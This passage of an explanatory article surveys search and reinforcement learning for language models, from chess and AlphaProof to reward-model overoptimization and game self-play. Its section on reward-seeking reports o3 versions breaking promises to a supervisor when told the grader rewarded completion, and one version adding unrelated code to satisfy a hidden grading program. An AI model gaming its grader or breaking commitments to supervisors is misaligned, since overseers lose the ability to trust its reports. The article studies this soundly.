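Seven rounds of training on search results followed. In each round, the program processed hundreds of thousands of positions in this way:

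1. The current model analyzes a position and names three promising moves.
2. It analyzes the position after each of those moves.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the program discards the original position and starts again from the one the model misjudged. It gives up after five attempts.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the starting position, including why the other moves are worse.
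5. The next version of QUEEN learns to write this explanation from the starting position alone.

The third step selects positions that are slightly too hard for the current model but that it can handle one move later. After training, the model can directly write analyses that previously required a one-turn search. The next round starts from these better analyses, so the gains can build up, as they do in AlphaZero.

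Stockfish's evaluations determine which moves count as mistakes. If all three of the model's moves are bad, the program replaces the worst with Stockfish's choice. The program also compares the line of play in the new explanation with the model's original line. Where they first differ, it checks both moves with Stockfish and discards the explanation if the new move is worse. Finally, it replaces the numerical evaluation in the text with Stockfish's. Between 150,000 and 283,000 explanations per round passed this filter.

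AlphaZero's corrections come from game results, while QUEEN's come from Stockfish, a much stronger player. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn from search results written as prose, but not that it could have improved on its own searches without Stockfish.

QUEEN's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each figure is based on only 32 games, so the drop after the fifth round may be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be explained that way.

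To find out how much Leela contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced its network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They tested this version before the seven rounds, because repeating those would have cost too much. It was rated 514, compared with 1782 for the full model at the same stage. The 514 is probably the bottom of the scale, since another model that lost all 32 of its games got the same rating. The puzzle results are more informative. Without Leela's network, the share of first moves that weren't mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The network was clearly essential to a good start, but it isn't known how much a model without it would have improved over seven rounds.

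The finished QUEEN still plays worse than the Leela network inside it, but in 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a move other than Leela's preferred one 53.8% of the time.

QUEEN's explanations improved less than its moves. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol's own analyses scored 3.61. Stockfish can only check the moves, so a false remark about a fork can pass the filter if the moves around it are good.

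### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker needs no stronger player, only a program that can tell whether an answer is right. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one. For programming tasks, it ran the code on test cases. Each answer then received an advantage:

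advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

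Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. At the start of each update, it pushes the parameters in the same direction as this loss would:

loss = −advantage × log p(answer)

Here log p(answer) is the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. This is the loss from pretraining, except that the text comes from the model itself and carries a weight, which is negative for wrong answers. (DeepSeek's full objective also limits how far a single update can go and penalizes the model for drifting from a recent version of itself.)

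| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms of the loss | (z − v)² − π·log p | −advantage × log p(answer) |
| What the policy learns from | The search's preferences at every move | One score for each complete answer |
| Search during training | 800 simulations per move | None: 16 independent answers |
| Evaluation of unfinished work | Yes, trained on the results of games | None |
| What decides success | The rules of the game | A known answer or test cases |
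| Starting point | Random parameters | A pretrained language model |

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both learn from results instead of human examples, but AlphaZero gets much more detailed feedback. Its search compares the options at every move, while R1-Zero gets a single score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. If a correct answer contains a wrong step that didn't affect the result, training makes that step more likely along with the rest.

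AlphaZero started with random parameters. If R1-Zero had done the same, it would have had few if any successes to learn from, because random text almost never solves a mathematics problem.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek also tried to train a reasoning model the way AlphaZero learned. The team had the model mark the steps in its answers so that Monte Carlo tree search could branch between them. A pretrained value model guided the search by scoring partial answers. The team planned to train both models on the solutions the search found, then repeat the cycle.

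*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this didn't scale. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, so the team limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre answers. The value model, which guides every step of the search, was also hard to train. Its errors send the search in the wrong direction, and the system can't keep improving unless the value model gets better each round.

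The team points out that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work, and that MCTS can still help a finished model if a good value model is available. *DeepSearch* (2025) later combined a tree search with this kind of reinforcement learning. It reports that its model averaged 62.95% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, the best result at the time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and that training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

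### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

Tree search had already worked well in formal mathematics, where each step has an exact result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

In AlphaProof, a position is the list of statements still to prove and what the proof may assume. A move is a tactic, a short command that transforms this list. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, much as the rules of chess determine the position after a move. A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

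The search follows AlphaZero's pattern, with changes to suit proofs. Nobody can list every possible tactic, so the program samples some from the network and discards those that Lean rejects. It merges tactics that lead to the same position, and it samples more at positions that the search visits often.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which must be proved. This resembles an opponent's turn in chess, where a plan must work against every reply. AlphaProof concentrates on the part that looks hardest and scores the whole position by its longest branch. Unlike a chess program, it never has to commit to a move, so it can keep extending one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

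These features avoid much of the trouble DeepSeek had. Lean defines what counts as a step, tracks the exact state of the proof, and determines with certainty whether the proof is finished. A poor estimate from the network can waste time but can't cause Lean to accept a wrong proof.

AlphaProof still needed pretraining on code and mathematical text, followed by about 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs. It also needed problems, since it has no opponent to create new situations. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong (40% in a test on 50 olympiad problems), but AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a wrongly translated statement. It then learned from the proofs and disproofs it found and ignored its failed attempts.

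For very hard problems, AlphaProof trains again on hundreds of thousands of variations written by Gemini, such as simpler or more general versions of the problem. The table shows the share of problems solved in two collections, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for school students and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A chip-hour is one hour on one of Google's AI chips.

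| Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With 360 times as much search, AlphaProof solved 10 to 12 percentage points more of the problems. After extra training, it solved many that search alone had not, but this took much more computation.

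At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Each solution took two or three days of extra training, while the human contestants had only hours. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

### The mathematical results of 2026

A year later, OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with a different method. The Decoder reports that the company used a general reasoning model that it had not tailored to the olympiad.

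In February 2026, OpenAI used a model to attempt the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians who had solved them but not published the answers. OpenAI (2026) judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct and lost its initial confidence in another. People guided the model by hand during the attempt, and the company later published prompts that imitate this guidance. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI came to believe a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such problems.

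In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs that a model had generated entirely. Staff helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success, so the ten proofs don't establish how often the model succeeds.

OpenAI has also released the prompt that produced one successful proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in enough effort.

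The most detailed account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company's system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when a fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The work involved about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a language model that can use tools and exchange messages. It went roughly as follows:

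1. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution.
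4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on.
5. One group found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Putting it into Lean and checking it took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours.

This was a search in a broad sense. The groups explored different branches, and effort shifted toward the promising ones, but people made the main decisions about where to shift it. Each branch was a whole approach to the problem, not a single step. OpenAI describes no tree search, no numerical evaluation of unfinished proofs, and no details of how it trained the model. AlphaProof runs every step through Lean, while OpenAI reports using Lean only after the agents had finished, although the agents could run code as they worked.

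The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge gave people a larger part in the search. Scientific American reports that they adopted two other mathematicians' approach and used Anthropic's language models to work through the possibilities. In August 2026 this led to their own proof of a breakdown in fluids without viscosity, which they checked in Lean.

### Calling an engine or writing one

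A language model that can use tools can run Stockfish and pass on its move instead of searching for one itself, in which case it plays exactly as well as Stockfish. A model can also write a game program. Language models wrote the code for Carlini's chess engines on the 1990s computer, though he had existing engines to start from.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested how well language models write programs that play StarCraft, a war game in which both players build bases and command armies without taking turns. Each model had one hour to write a program in C++. It started with a skeleton program that could only gather resources, the source code of three simple opponents, and tools for playing practice games and reading the logs. The finished program then played on its own.

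GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the October 2026 test, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written programs. The time limit accounts for some of this gap. Models that played more practice games against the seven strongest opponents generally scored higher. GPT-6 Astra started playing these opponents early in the hour, while its program was still losing to them.

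## What breaks when rules, simulator or result are missing

The language models that wrote StarCraft programs can also draft a contract or discuss a poem, while AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go. The network's limits don't show that AlphaZero's training method suits only board games, because whether a trained engine transfers to new tasks is a separate question from whether its training method does.

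A trained engine does not transfer to other tasks. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, always starting from random parameters. The chess network has no output for placing a stone on one of Go's 361 points, and no input for a patient's symptoms.

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, changing only the encoding of boards and moves and the scale of the exploration noise. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. But all three games meet the same five conditions, so these results don't show what happens when one is missing.

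### Without an exact simulator

A chess program can work out exactly which position follows a move, but a program that advises a company has to predict how customers will react to a higher price, and then how competitors will react to that. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors compound. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only 36% of 20-step predictions are right throughout. Raising that to 90% would take 99.5% accuracy at each step.

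This calculation treats every error as equally serious, but many are harmless. Errors can also cause further errors, because a wrong prediction may describe a situation unlike anything in the training data.

Search makes the problem worse because the program compares the predicted results of many plans and picks the one that looks best. It therefore tends to choose plans that prediction errors make look better than they are. For example, if it predicts profits correctly for nine possible prices but wrongly predicts that doubling the price will lose no customers, it will recommend doubling the price.

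A company can limit the damage by raising its price, watching sales for a month and planning again from the real figures. This corrects errors about steps already taken, but not about those still ahead. Real steps are also slow and hard to undo, whereas a chess program can try a move and take it back thousands of times a second.

Another option is to learn the simulator from data. MuZero did this, but long searches with its learned model helped much less in Atari games than in Go. In an interview summarized in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On this view, a learned simulator can be useful, but nobody can train it once and then rely on it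 as AlphaZero relies on the rules of chess.

### Without a short list of moves

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. A good policy rules out almost all of these sequences, so the total matters less than it seems to. If only two tokens were plausible at each step, about a million sequences would remain, which a computer could easily list.

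A bigger difficulty is that a token is a poor unit to search over. Different chess moves lead to different positions, while an essay makes much the same argument whether it uses "but" or "however". A search could therefore compare a hundred phrasings of one idea without considering a second idea. A chess engine can detect when two move orders have led to the same position, but no simple test shows that two paragraphs have the same meaning. An unfinished argument is also hard to evaluate because its success may depend on the part not yet written.

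These difficulties help explain why DeepSeek's tree search failed while AlphaProof's, which works with exact steps in Lean, succeeded.

Developers can avoid having to evaluate unfinished text by searching over whole answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n complete answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This still requires a way to score the finished answers.

### Why more search can make the answer worse

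A program can check a sum against the known answer, but it can't check a eulogy or a business plan that way. The usual substitute is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer.

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and the judge's scores have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest positive error, so its score is about 2.5 too high on average. With 10,000 answers, its score is about 3.9 too high.

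Random errors of this kind waste some of the search but don't make its result worse. Suppose the errors and the answers' true quality each have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scored of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. For 10,000 answers, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The winner's score is about twice its true quality, but searching longer still finds better answers.

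More search becomes harmful when a few answers exploit a flaw in the judge. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 gets a score of 10 but has a true quality of −5. It might be a confident, well-organized answer that contains a dangerous mistake. The table shows what happens to the average quality of the winner (the numbers are invented):

| Number of answers | True quality of the winner without the flaw | Chance that at least one answer exploits the flaw | True quality of the winner with the flaw |
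|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | almost 100% | −5.0 |

The judge's score for the winner rises all the way down the table, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think the search was improving.

Chess engines also tend to pick overrated moves, but they then examine the positions that follow. If a line ends in checkmate, the engine uses the actual result instead of its estimate. KataGo's trouble with surrounded rings of stones shows that this correction can come too late. Best-of-n sampling with a learned judge never gets such a correction, because the same judge scores every additional answer.

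### Measuring the damage

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect without paying people to rate huge numbers of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against these, and treated the large reward model's scores as the true quality.

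The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

where α describes the initial gain, β describes the damage, and d measures how far the selection shifts the answers from what the model normally writes. More precisely, d is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This makes d about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β) and is back where it started when d = α/β. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

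Gao and colleagues show mathematically that random errors like those in the first example can't cause the decline. They think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

Larger judges, and judges trained on more comparisons, withstood optimization better. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning against a judge produced the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate judge.

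More human comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of the answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a question. The limit depends on the smaller of two quantities, the amount of optimization and the logarithm of the amount of data. If data is the limiting factor, then ignoring the constants, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

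The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is unrealistic because a judge can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. But the researchers found a similar pattern with real language models. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a model with 70 billion parameters, then used each judge to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new questions. The highest true score reached with each judge grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

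Both experiments used a large model in place of human raters, so they probably understate the problem. People can also prefer an answer that only looks right, and a judge that predicted their choices perfectly would make the same mistake.

### When the model learns what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A grader can be a learned judge or an ordinary program that scores the output.

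This is hard to test because a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty.
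3. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward completion | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
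| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Testing it only under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about details such as quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more often. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed much less during training.

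These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. Still, the comparison between two copies of the same model is strong evidence that the belief about the grader caused the difference in behavior.

In open-ended tasks, the grader's score can differ from what the developers want, and a more capable model may be better at finding where it does. AlphaZero could not develop this problem in chess, because the rules decide the result and the developers wanted it to win.

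### Written criteria and newer judges

Developers can make a judge more reliable by giving it written criteria. For medical advice, they can ask whether it mentions a dangerous drug interaction, whether it sends a patient with chest pain to a doctor, and whether it invents a study. Each of these questions is easier to answer consistently than whether the advice is good, and people can inspect the list.

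But the list of criteria is still a substitute for what people want. Training gives no weight to a criterion that nobody wrote down, and a model may satisfy the list without doing the task well. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of o3 that found a hidden grading program in its workspace and added unrelated code because the program checked for it. They picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

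Developers can also replace the judge as the model changes, by asking people to rate the newest answers and training a new judge on their choices. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' formula is

true score = d(α − β log d)

If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new judge, the formula predicts

true score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Ten rounds would therefore add about 2.3βd to the true score. This estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances can be added together, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The remedy also needs a steady supply of human ratings.

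### Does practice at games improve general reasoning?

Games could still help with other tasks if playing them made a model better at reasoning in general. The training data would be unlimited, and no judge would be needed.

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Training made the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely, adjusting for the average result in each role because moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage. Without this adjustment, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

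The researchers then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
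| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the scores of the three base models by 8 to 10.5 points. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' improvement may therefore have come from learning to use abilities they already had.

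Results in other games support this explanation. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%, the same as the ordinary instruction-trained version of the model. Playing tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the base model had probably failed at something basic, such as answering in the required form.

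Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of opponent mattered too. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains leveled off as the model learned to exploit its opponent. In self-play, the opponent kept improving. This suggests that the models learned more than an answer format, but the gains in the already trained models were small, so they may not have learned much more.

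*Stratagem* (2026) points out that rewarding only wins can teach facts about one game, such as that a king beats a queen, instead of ways of reasoning that work elsewhere. Its method gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general and adapts to the situation. This improved the model's mathematics, general reasoning and programming. However, something now has to judge the reasoning, so the method loses part of the advantage of using game results, which the rules decide without a separate judge.

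*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a larger effect from logic puzzles. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics problems in either stage. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Some earlier studies had mixed mathematics problems into their puzzle training, so the source of the improvement was unclear. This study is better evidence that puzzle training transfers to mathematics, but mathematics also has definite answers, so the result does not show that puzzles improve legal or medical judgment.

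### How far the method can reach

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They date the start of this era to AlphaProof in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Physics World reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". He has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, gives the company's valuation as $5 billion.

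Silver and Sutton propose replacing human judgments with measured results, which they call grounded rewards. For example, a health agent could check whether a user slept better, and a scientific agent could measure whether a material became stronger. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that their account neglects how much people learn from one another through language. AlphaProof supports both views, since it learned from its own proofs, but only after training on text and proofs written by people.

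One serious weakness of learned judges is that a persuasive explanation can earn a bad answer a high score. Measuring results directly, such as by testing a material's strength, would remove that weakness, but developers would still have to choose what to measure. For example, an agent rewarded for how long people sleep might recommend sedatives to those who would be better off without them.

Real results also arrive slowly. A health agent giving sleep advice to a million users would need 44 nights to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from its chess games in nine hours. Each result would also be harder to interpret, because sleep depends on much besides the advice. Nor can the agent start with random advice, the way AlphaZero started with random moves. Interpretation and safety are smaller problems in materials research, where a laboratory can repeat an experiment and a failed sample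 harms nobody. Learning from experience should therefore spread first to tasks with quick, safe and repeatable measurements.

There is more disagreement about tasks without such measurements. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

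Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, the same training methods work on hard-to-check tasks but more slowly, and skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark compares models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues.

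His examples are good evidence against the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about the hardest open-ended work. Rating an argument is easier than coming up with a new one. Each benchmark also covers a task that someone has already found a way to score, so an agent's improvement on it may not carry over to research whose value nobody can yet judge.

The rejected papers, however, show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If Todd is right, reviewers should start accepting some of the papers within a few years.
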